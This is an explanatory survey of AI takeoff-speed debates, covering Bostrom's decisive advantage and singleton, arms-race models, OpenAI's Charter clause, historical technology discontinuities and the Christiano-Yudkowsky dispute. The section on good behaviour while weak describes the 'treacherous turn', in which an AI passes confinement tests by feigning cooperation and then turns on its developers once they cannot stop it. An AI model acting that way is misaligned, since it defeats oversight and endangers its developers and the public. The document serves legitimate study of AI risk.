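He used "fast" to mean a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, which would leave people no time for anything they had not prepared in advance. A moderate takeoff would last months or years, so governments could respond but would have little time to test new policies or build new institutions. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries and give people time to negotiate treaties and train experts.

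The post's author did not think the argument for a fast takeoff held. One reader in *Superintelligence 6* objected that spare hardware and unread text could each give only one boost, and that developers had probably used up both already. Later events supported the objection about text, since developers trained language models on much of the internet long before those models could do most intellectual work. That boost therefore came before AGI. That leaves the claim that optimisation power would rise enormously. New money and staff can multiply the effort of a small, obscure project many times over, but not that of a project that already employs many of the world's specialists. For a large project, the argument therefore depends mostly on how much research the AI can do itself.

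### When a lead becomes decisive

To estimate how long the leader's advantage might last, Bostrom looked at technology races between states in the twentieth century. The table gives the dates for several of them.

| Technology | First | Second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 (partial design) or November 1955 (full design) | 9 months or 3 years |
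| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

Most of these leads lasted between a few months and a few years. If AI projects were similarly spaced, the first project would almost certainly complete a takeoff of days or weeks before the second began its own. If takeoff lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time and none would get far ahead. With a moderate takeoff, either outcome would be possible.

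A head start matters more when capability grows faster. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is only 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every three months, the leader is 4 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, 67 million times. A lead that matters little at ordinary rates of progress could become a decisive strategic advantage during takeoff. Its holder could then establish what Bostrom called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top.

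The arithmetic assumes that the follower stays six months behind. Hanson's point about shared discoveries counts against this, and so does the history of the fission bomb, since Soviet spies had copied much of the American design. But Bostrom thought an AI project might keep its advantage more easily than earlier leaders did. Companies and states become harder to manage as they grow, because their members want different things. Copies of one AI could all have the same goal, so a project made up of them might avoid this problem as it grew.

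A large advantage in intelligence might still not bring an equally large advantage in power. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom for assuming that it would. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small improvement in the brain gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that much larger increases in brain size and complexity earlier in evolution had no such effect. A superintelligence would also need time to build factories or win over allies, and rivals could use that time to catch up.

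### The nuclear monopoly as a test

A project with a decisive advantage might also choose not to use it. Bostrom's test case was 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The United States could have threatened or attacked the Soviet Union to stop it from building a bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking early, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for at least threatening to. The United States could also have used its monopoly to bargain for an international authority strong enough to prevent any country from having nuclear weapons.

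The American government tried a version of the second course in 1946, when it presented the Baruch Plan. Under the plan, an international agency would control uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would not be able to veto punishments for breaking the rules. Stalin, whose side could expect to lose most votes, refused. The United States did not go to war over it, and its monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The United States had also overestimated its lead, since American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

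This advantage was probably not decisive. The United States had only about ten bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response to an attack. The case still shows that a government can hold a dangerous monopoly for years without trying to dominate the world.

Bostrom thought a human organisation might hold back from using a decisive advantage because its members disagreed, had moral objections, feared the risks or were satisfied with what they already had. He thought an AI would be more likely to use such an advantage, because it might have none of these restraints. The nuclear precedent is therefore most relevant to a controllable AGI, where people still decide what to do with the advantage, and gives little reason to expect restraint from a system that its developers cannot control.

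### Good behaviour while weak

Bostrom argued that watching a system in a confined environment before giving it any power would not show whether it was safe in the most important case, when the system had hostile goals and was clever enough to understand its situation. Such a system would see that good behaviour was the best way to get out. It would cooperate while it was weak and turn on its developers once they could no longer stop it. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn".

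A test is useful to the extent that safe and unsafe systems give different results. Suppose developers think a system is equally likely to be safe or hostile, and a safe system always passes. If a hostile system passes only 10 percent of the time, a pass cuts the probability of hostility from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If a hostile system understands the test and passes 99 percent of the time, the probability stays just under 50 percent. Repeating the test would not help much if the system recognised it every time.

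Bostrom thought a long record of improving safety could mislead people. In his scenario, early automated vehicles and weapons would cause accidents, and better systems would cause fewer. Developers, investors and officials would conclude that smarter AI was safer. But that pattern could reverse without warning once a system could plan around its developers.

The turn can happen even if the AI deceives no one at first. Bostrom imagined an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being helpful. Once it is powerful enough, it finds that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. Its earlier behaviour was sincere, but the developers could learn little from it about what the same goal would lead to when the system had more options.

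The argument is strongest for a system that can already plan well and knows when people are watching. Weaker systems may try to deceive people and do it badly, or reveal bad goals because they do not realize they should hide them. If arrival is gradual, developers may therefore catch early versions of the problem, but they would still have to work out whether later systems had become safe or only better at hiding bad goals.

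### A model of the race

Competition can make even a careful developer take risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and whoever builds it decides the outcome for all of them. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
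- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- μ is the importance of capability. If μ is high, differences in skill usually decide the race, and cutting safety gains little.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then either works safely, with probability *s*, or causes a disaster, with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. In the model's Nash equilibrium, each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it given what the others do.

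Take first the version in which nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is ε*se*/μ. In return it runs an extra risk of ε whenever it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when

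*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more.

With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half. If both start with complete safety, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and there is no risk of disaster. If one team then lowers its safety to about 0.82, its chance of winning rises to 67 percent and its chance of winning safely rises to 54 percent. The other team has the same reason to cut its own safety, and the cuts continue until both reach one half. Each team again wins half the time, but half of all wins now end in disaster, so each team's chance of winning safely has fallen to 25 percent. Both would have done better if both had kept complete safety, but a team that did so alone would be less likely to win.

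### What the teams know about each other

In another version, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A weak team has a reason to take less care over safety, because it will probably lose otherwise. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each sets its safety at half its capability. The winner's capability is two thirds on average, so its safety averages one third, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent.

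If every team knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader always wins, and the highest safety level it can safely choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by enmity. If the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the next team 0.5, that level is only 0.3 at full enmity. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would cut its own precautions to overtake it. At an enmity of 0.5, the level rises to 0.6, because the second team would rather let the leader win than take the risk needed to overtake it. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

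The formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The most surprising result is that the race is safest when teams know nothing about their chances. They then all choose the same level of safety, while better-informed teams skimp on safety when they are weak or the race is close. Compared with each team knowing only its own capability, publishing every team's capability improves safety in the table when enmity is low and reduces it when capability matters more.

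Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, for example, the risk is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that version and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that merging teams would help in most cases, and that trust or shared aims between teams would also reduce the danger.

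These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or enmity for real AI developers and the model leaves out much that could change their behaviour. In the model, a team cannot get ahead and then pause to test its system, or learn from a small accident. Safety work only slows a team down, although in practice a more reliable system may also be more useful. The most important simplification is that the first AI decides everything. If AGI arrived gradually and early failures were survivable, a reckless developer could lose customers or face new laws before it reached the dangerous stage. The model does show that teams can run a risk they would all prefer to avoid, even if they all understand it.

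### Openness and the lead

AI companies and universities published much of their research in the 2010s, which spread knowledge but also helped competitors keep up with each other. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, asked whether this was good for the world. He distinguished openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because each could have different effects. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term.

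His main worry concerned the period around the arrival of advanced AI. If openness about code and science left several developers close together, a developer might be unable to win while using any safety method that caused delay or limited performance. For example, a developer that is a year ahead and needs six months to test its system properly can do the tests and still finish first. If published research has cut its lead to two months, the same tests put it four months behind.

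A rival that copies published safety methods becomes safer without necessarily becoming faster, so openness about safety does not have this drawback. Bostrom also thought openness about goals was plausibly good in both the short and long run. He was less sure about openness about capabilities, which fits the race model's mixed results.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. A long lead gives one developer time to work on safety, but it also gives that developer more power and makes its work harder for outsiders to check. Bostrom noted that the balance depends partly on whose interests count. People alive now could gain from progress that comes soon enough to help them, whereas someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would accept a delay for a small reduction in extinction risk. Companies also had reasons to publish. Bostrom pointed out that firms that do original research build the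 skill they need to follow the latest work elsewhere. This suggests that a company would struggle to keep a lead based on ideas alone if its competitors also did serious research.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI proposed another way out of the race. According to the programmer Willison (2026), it first published its Charter, a statement of the principles it would follow in developing AGI, in April 2018. In the Charter, OpenAI worries that the last stage of development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

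In the race model's terms, such a promise lowers enmity, because a company willing to help a careful rival does not treat that rival's success as a defeat. It also leaves one fewer team in the race once the company steps aside. If the leader believed the promise, it could then use more of its lead to work on safety.

OpenAI's Charter promises that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it, but this clause gives limited assurance. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival meets those conditions, and it has strong commercial reasons to find fault. The Charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which OpenAI would have to estimate even though the best evidence may be secret. If AGI arrived suddenly, this would be harder, since nobody might see it coming two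 years ahead. The clause gives no way to choose between several projects that are equally close, and it doesn't require OpenAI to slow down if OpenAI is in front. The rival would also have to accept the help, which could mean opening its most valuable research to a competitor. Elsewhere, the Charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address AGI's impact on society effectively, which gives it a reason to keep competing.

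The clause's legal standing changed when OpenAI restructured. For years, the agreement that governed OpenAI's commercial arm put the Charter's principles above profit, as the campaign Not For Private Gain pointed out. In October 2025 OpenAI turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the new company will publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Delaware's attorney general required the company to use those principles as a condition of not objecting to the change, according to the state's news service, Delaware News (2025).

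Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this as a renewal of the promise to stop and assist. It added that the promise would legally bind the company only if the certificate of incorporation included it, which it does not. The two attorneys general can still enforce their agreements with OpenAI, but a duty to use a set of principles leaves far more room for interpretation than a duty to stop competing at a defined point.

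In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), set out five principles in *Our principles* but did not include the clause. He wrote that the company would probably need at times to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could involve a joint pause, but it does not commit OpenAI to give up its own project. Euronews (2026) reported in a heading that OpenAI would no longer step aside. This goes further than Altman's text, which neither withdrew the Charter nor mentioned it, and the clause was still on the company's website in June. Altman promised to be open about when and why the company's principles changed, but he did not explain why he left the clause out.

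In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to state in its first annual report on its mission whether it still stood by the 2018 clause and how it had prepared to carry it out. On November 30 OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which praises commercial competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power, and proposes shared safety standards. Such standards would let every developer stay in the race under common rules, without one having to leave it as the 2018 clause would require.

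## The case for gradual arrival, 2015 to 2020

Bostrom's account of a decisive strategic advantage and the race model of Armstrong and colleagues both assume that a single system settles the outcome. This is plausible if AGI arrives suddenly, but much less so if several developers already have systems that are nearly as good. Between 2015 and 2020, a few researchers looked for evidence about which of these was more likely. AI Impacts studied how often other technologies had advanced in sudden jumps, and Paul Christiano argued that weaker AI systems would transform the world before AGI did.

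### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts wanted a base rate for abrupt progress, meaning how often one should expect a technology to jump before considering anything special about it. The group gathered about ninety suggestions of such progress from social media, a bounty on its website and image searches for graphs with sudden rises (AI Impacts, 2019). When it published this account, it had not finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions. For each of the rest, the researchers chose a measure, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical figures for it.

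The study covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis. AI Impacts found a jump of at least ten years' progress in 20 trends, and one of at least a century's progress in 15. Some of these jumps came from sparse or noisy data, which would have made any forecast unreliable. In 12 trends, a jump of at least a century's progress clearly broke with an established pattern. Ten events produced all of the jumps in these 12 trends.

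| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
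| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve trends out of 38 is 32 percent, but AI Impacts had deliberately picked technologies that looked abrupt, so it treats this figure as a loose upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and supposed that a third of those would meet the stricter standard, which would be 8 percent of the total. The chance in any short period is much lower. On average, each trend in the AI Impacts study had a large, clear jump about once in a thousand years, or a 2 percent chance in twenty years. Grace (2020), a main author of the study, concluded in *Discontinuous progress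 in history* that jumps were uncommon but more common than she had thought.

Features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps of ten years or more per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Measures close to a technology's main purpose jumped less often than side features did. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that this is because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find many small ones. If so, the general usefulness of AI should rise fairly smoothly.

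The first transatlantic flight shows the risk of relying on this too much. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had that range in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships. By the time a plane could make the crossing in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. An AI system's skill at research might likewise improve steadily but have little effect until the system was reliable enough to work unsupervised. Grace adds that people who had followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the similar jump in 1957, so jumps of this kind can sometimes be foreseen.

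Fifteen trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the change and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. If this pattern holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### Nuclear explosives and chess programs

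Nuclear weapons are one of the largest jumps in the study and a common example of sudden technological change. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate if that progress was exponential, and more than 3,000 years under other reasonable assumptions.

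The same researchers found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. A nuclear bomb equivalent to 20,000 tons of TNT cost about $335 million to make in 2014 prices, or $16,800 per ton. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project raised this to $111,000 per ton. TNT had cost about $10,400 per ton in 1920. The comparison is rough and somewhat favors TNT, because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of the bomb.

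Other measures of cost look less smooth. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* uses the cost per person killed. By that measure, the wartime atomic bombs cost about as much as firebombing, even including the Manhattan Project, but by 1950 atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper. A tenfold gain in five years is very fast, and a country under attack would also care how much a single aircraft could destroy. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that people can make history look smooth by picking the measure and the period to suit their story. This is a weakness of the method when applied to AGI. The control claim depends on whether a system could overpower its opponents, and nobody has a historical trend for that.

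Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explained that Yudkowsky's analogy with Fermi's reactor described a single pile going from almost inert to highly reactive, whereas the jump in bombs was between one generation of explosives and the next. AI Impacts thinks the bomb was powerful mainly because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, not because of the chain reaction.

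Computer chess had no comparable break. A Swedish association rates chess programs by playing them against each other on standard computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports that the best rating rose in nearly a straight line from 1984 to 2018, a period in which machines overtook the human world champion. The most noticeable departure came in 2008, when the rating jumped by four years' worth of progress. The association began using faster computers and tested a strong new program at about the same time.

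The only other AI trend in the study was in image recognition. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major competition in 2012 and drew many researchers to deep learning, was less than ten years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on only two years of earlier results. Chess and image recognition are also narrow tasks, so neither shows how progress in general ability would look.

### Reasons why AGI might be an exception

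A low base rate would matter little if AGI had an unusual property that made a jump likely. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, complained that years of debate had changed few minds and announced a collection of the arguments for a jump. AI Impacts gave a reply and a verdict on most of them. The table combines closely related arguments.

| Reason to expect a jump | Reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
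| Small changes, perhaps mainly in brain size, put humans far ahead of other apes | Evolution was not selecting for what humans do best, and shared culture may explain the lead | Weak, though further research could strengthen it |
| AI that improves AI creates a feedback loop | Feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world | The reply holds for now |
| Intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare | Weak |
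| Developers could run many copies of the first AGI at once | The copies would replace copies of slightly worse software | Confused, unless something else causes a jump first |
| The first AGI, as a new kind of thing, may start at a high level | Where an ability is important, people usually have a weaker way to get the same result | Unlikely |
| AlphaZero learned several board games with one design | A single case would not make other jumps much more likely | Not investigated |
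| A machine that can do every part of a job will be far better than people at some parts | People can often use machines for those parts earlier | Answered, unless history contains a pattern that researchers missed |
| A small technical gain can cross a threshold with a large payoff | Developers will spend heavily to cross it | Weak |
| Overtaking humans is itself a threshold | People vary in skill, and the comparison varies by task | Weak |

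The reply about copies depends on an analogy with ordinary software. A company that writes a better audio player can install it on millions of computers at once, but those computers already have a player that is almost as good. If someone wrote AGI software while the next best system was a chatbot, rapid copying would make the jump much larger. AI Impacts concludes that copying can magnify a jump but can't cause one by itself.

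The reply about thresholds is economic. Suppose a gun is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second, and current guns manage 100. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. Its speed would be a jump, but its value for money would not, because buyers would pay so much more for it. This assumes that investors know in advance where the threshold is. Few physicists believed nuclear weapons were possible until a few years before the first one, so nobody could have funded gradual progress towards them in the decades before.

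Several of these replies assume that a slightly worse system would already exist, which is close to what they are meant to prove. They show that AGI would fit the usual pattern if it had useful forerunners, but not that it would have them. AI Impacts said that a quantitative model in which intelligence grew very fast would change its mind about the feedback loop, and researchers built such models in the following years. Grace suspected that she was missing something, because so many people who had thought about the subject disagreed with her.

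### Christiano's test and his main argument

Christiano published an essay, *Takeoff speeds*, in February 2018. He thought the real disagreement was about the period before AGI. On the sudden view, the world still looks much as it did in 2018 when one developer is about to gain overwhelming power, whereas Christiano expected weaker AI to have changed the world radically by then. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay passage by passage.

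To make the disagreement testable, Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubled. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. At 3 percent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. If growth rose to 15, 20, 25 and 30 percent in successive years, output would more than double over those four years, and the prediction would hold even if output doubled again the next year. The prediction would fail if growth jumped from 3 percent one year to 100 percent the next.

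The argument for gradual arrival has two premises. Developers will probably build a slightly worse AI before an extremely intelligent one, because a worse version of something is easier to make. The slightly worse AI would also affect economic growth and military power nearly as much. Together, these premises imply that growth will already be very fast before AGI arrives. Christiano thought this pattern had held very well for other technologies, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

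He applied the same reasoning to the intelligence explosion. AI that speeds up AI research slightly would come first, then AI that speeds it up a good deal, then AI that speeds it up enormously. A feedback loop could therefore lead to runaway growth without any jump. Training a much larger model would also be unlikely to produce a sudden gain, because somebody would probably have trained a somewhat smaller one first.

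History mostly fits the test. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The only exceptions it found were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming was spreading. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception. But estimates of output for such early periods are very rough, and the few changes in growth in history are a small sample for predicting the next one.

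Martin (2020), in *Modelling Continuous Progress*, showed how the test would work in a model based on Bostrom's equation. Intelligence *I* grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *cI* + *s* *f*(*I*) *I*<sup>2</sup>,

where *c* is the effort of outside researchers, *s* is the strength of self-improvement, and *f*(*I*) is the share of its intelligence that the system can use to improve itself. If AGI is a sudden breakthrough, *f* leaps from 0 to 1 at a certain level of intelligence. If abilities develop gradually, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve around that level.

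With *s* set high and the model scaled so that output at first doubles every 23 years, the gradual version gives successive doublings of about nine years, four years and one year. The sudden version gives two doublings of 23 years and then one of about a year. The gradual version also speeds up earlier, as Christiano had predicted. Martin called the step from intelligence to economic output an "irresponsible assumption". The model shows that the test can separate the two views if output follows intelligence closely, but it gives no evidence about which curve AI will follow.

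### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano took the comparison between chimpanzees and humans more seriously than any other argument for a jump. If an AI slightly below human level were only as useful as a chimpanzee, his second premise would be false. He replied that chimpanzees are poor at science because evolution selected them for other skills. A fairly simple change might therefore have made their descendants much better at building technology or learning from each other.

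Evolution also favours whatever immediately helps an individual leave more offspring, even though the main benefit of human intelligence goes to groups that accumulate knowledge over generations. Scientific ability could therefore rise suddenly as a side effect of slower changes in the traits under selection. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every version useful. Christiano expected an AI of roughly chimpanzee-level intelligence to be nothing like a real chimpanzee, because developers would have trained it for useful work.

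Richard Ngo examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He gave a 50 percent probability that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent probability that AI developers would keep pursuing every simple change that could make their systems much more powerful. A commenter calculated that if Christiano's argument needed both to be true, and they were independent, it had only a 15 percent chance of being right. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the evolutionary argument was a small part of the evidence and he was unsure he had framed the questions well.

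Ngo's best reason for doubt was that culture may be of little use to a species until it can copy skills accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill passes through ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent, it passes through twenty. A small improvement in memory or social skill could therefore make culture far more valuable, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. A commenter replied that skills differ in difficulty. Catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so the number of skills a species can pass on might grow smoothly even if each skill becomes learnable quite suddenly.

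In another exchange, Ngo suggested that human researchers might overlook powerful ideas, just as evolution had overlooked culture. For example, much of the field dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) set out the limits of simple ones. A commenter in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* answered that evolution had not overlooked anything, because it was selecting for something else. Similarly, someone who studies physics for years and then learns abstract algebra quickly seems to improve suddenly at algebra, but only because they weren't aiming to learn it before. If developers consistently select for useful AI, its usefulness need not jump in this way, even if they are not especially clever about it.

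Yudkowsky thought this missed the main lesson of evolution. A fairly small change to an ape brain had produced a mind that could build nuclear power stations, although its ancestors had used their brains to make stone tools and outwit each other. This shows that a small design change can produce a very wide range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano's argument explains why developers would look for useful partial versions, but it does not guarantee that they exist.

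A later essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, offers a different reason why AI might not repeat the human jump. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass knowledge on, they could use an enormous amount of learning that would previously have been lost. AI developers also train new models from scratch, but each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If each uses four times as much, all earlier models together used only a third as much as the latest. Even perfect reuse of their training would therefore add little compared with what culture added for humans.

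### Why AI might differ from other technologies

Ngo also questioned whether the record of bridges and explosives was a good guide to AI. The computing power available to AI researchers was growing exponentially, whereas few of the older technologies depended so directly on a resource that was rapidly becoming cheaper. The effect of this growth depends on how computing power and ideas interact. If one can replace the other, steady growth in computing power smooths out the irregular arrival of ideas. If ideas make computing power more productive, an idea found late could cause a much larger jump than the same idea found early, because researchers would immediately apply it to far more computers. Ngo thought AI had probably moved towards the second situation, but he was very uncertain.

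People also understand neural networks less well than machines they design part by part, because a training process adjusts the network and researchers see only the result. This makes it easier to miss an important idea. It also weakens Christiano's point about usefulness, since developers may be unable to describe the ability they want and may train on whatever is easy to measure. The abilities they care about would then appear as side effects, as the human ability to do science did. Ngo's example was GPT-3, a 2020 language model that learned to predict text and turned out to do many other tasks as well.

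These are good reasons to give the historical base rate less weight, but they do not always favour a jump. Christiano could accept that individual abilities appear suddenly in a model and still expect AI's overall usefulness to rise smoothly, as many separate gains add up. People can also do the tasks a system does badly, so a partly capable AI can be valuable in a way that a partly capable animal in the wild is not.

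### Output as a measure of AI progress

World output is a convenient measure because it combines many effects in one number, but it can lag far behind AI's capabilities. In their exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much this mattered. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI became powerful enough to end the world abruptly. He argued that an AI that designed a vaccine in an hour would hardly affect the economy, because scientists could already design one in a day and most of the remaining delay came from regulation and bureaucracy.

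The way economists measure output adds to the problem. Suppose output is measured with a fixed basket of goods, and AI makes half of the basket ten times cheaper to produce. The whole basket then costs 55 percent of what it did, so the same resources produce about 1.8 times as much. If AI instead makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, output only doubles, because the other half costs as much as before. Measured output therefore barely reflects a thousandfold difference in what AI can do.

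The four-year doubling of the economy in Christiano's test would be strong evidence of gradual arrival if it came before any one-year doubling, but its absence would not show that AGI had arrived suddenly, since capable forerunners might have existed without spreading through the economy. The test also doesn't separate smoothness from speed. If a series of systems, each slightly better than the last, took the economy from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling within eighteen months, arrival would be gradual, but there would be no time for a complete four-year doubling.

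### Many comparable systems

Gradual arrival lowers the stakes of controlling the first AGI, because a system's power depends on what others around it have. Christiano thought that an AI somewhat below human level would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage if it had appeared in the world of 2018. In the world he expected, the same system would face companies, governments and armies that already used AI nearly as capable. Its developers would still have to control it, but a single failure would be less likely to be decisive.

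There might also be no clear first AGI. Several developers would release systems that were each a little better than the last, and which one counted as the first AGI would depend on the definition. Safety would then depend on how well many developers controlled many systems. This favours what Yudkowsky in 2006 called a majoritarian strategy, which works if most developers cooperate. Such a strategy would protect poorly against a fault that all the leading systems shared, because they could fail together.

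In 2020, Garfinkel argued that people had wrongly treated the sudden emergence of AGI and an explosive aftermath as if each required the other. He doubted that AGI would emerge suddenly. If it emerged gradually, it might have no sudden or radical effect, and people might have ample time to deal with the risks. That would make it less urgent to prepare for an explosion straight after AGI. His point about having ample time is weaker than the rest, because Christiano also expected gradual arrival but thought that only years would separate very fast growth from even faster growth.

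Gradual progress might also fail to keep the leading systems close together. In comments on his model, Martin pointed out that fast enough gradual progress could have the same practical effect as a jump. The rest of the world would see one system pull away, even though each step in its development was small.

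## Would AGI come without weaker forerunners? The dispute of 2021 to 2025

Christiano's case for gradual arrival depends on weaker systems being valuable well before AGI. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of online conversations in the autumn of 2021. By then they had real systems to argue over, such as GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant.

### What each expected to see

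In the main conversation, published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano expected AI to become more useful gradually, in one industry after another. Programmers would get poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and these would speed up programming substantially before AGI arrived. He estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on computing hardware research, and guessed that annual spending would reach trillions before AI transformed the world. He thought a newcomer could hardly jump ahead of an industry that size. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending ever rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

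Christiano also gave a numerical example of how an intelligence explosion would build up gradually. In it, human researchers double the quality of AI systems once a year. When AI contributes as much as they do, progress is twice as fast, so the next doubling takes about six months and a later one three. He argued that AI would overtake human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they are. It would be strange for AI to overtake them only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, because a slower version would have overtaken them earlier. The one exception he allowed was that a very fast takeoff would be likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then suddenly started.

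Yudkowsky expected the world to look fairly normal until close to the end. He imagined a field full of "weird prototypes", one of which would prove decisive. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport, and the first nuclear reactor for a tiny part of military research. Similarly, the industry might invest trillions in AI while one team spent a billion dollars on the crucial approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million. He could also imagine AGI coming from the centre of the industry, but thought technology less typically developed that way.

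Christiano replied that if a prototype could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month. He also thought that a world in which such systems came out of nowhere should produce $100 billion products out of nowhere too. Yudkowsky blamed regulation for the absence of such products. He argued that a company whose AI was about to end the world might also be able to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end before officials finished reviewing the car.

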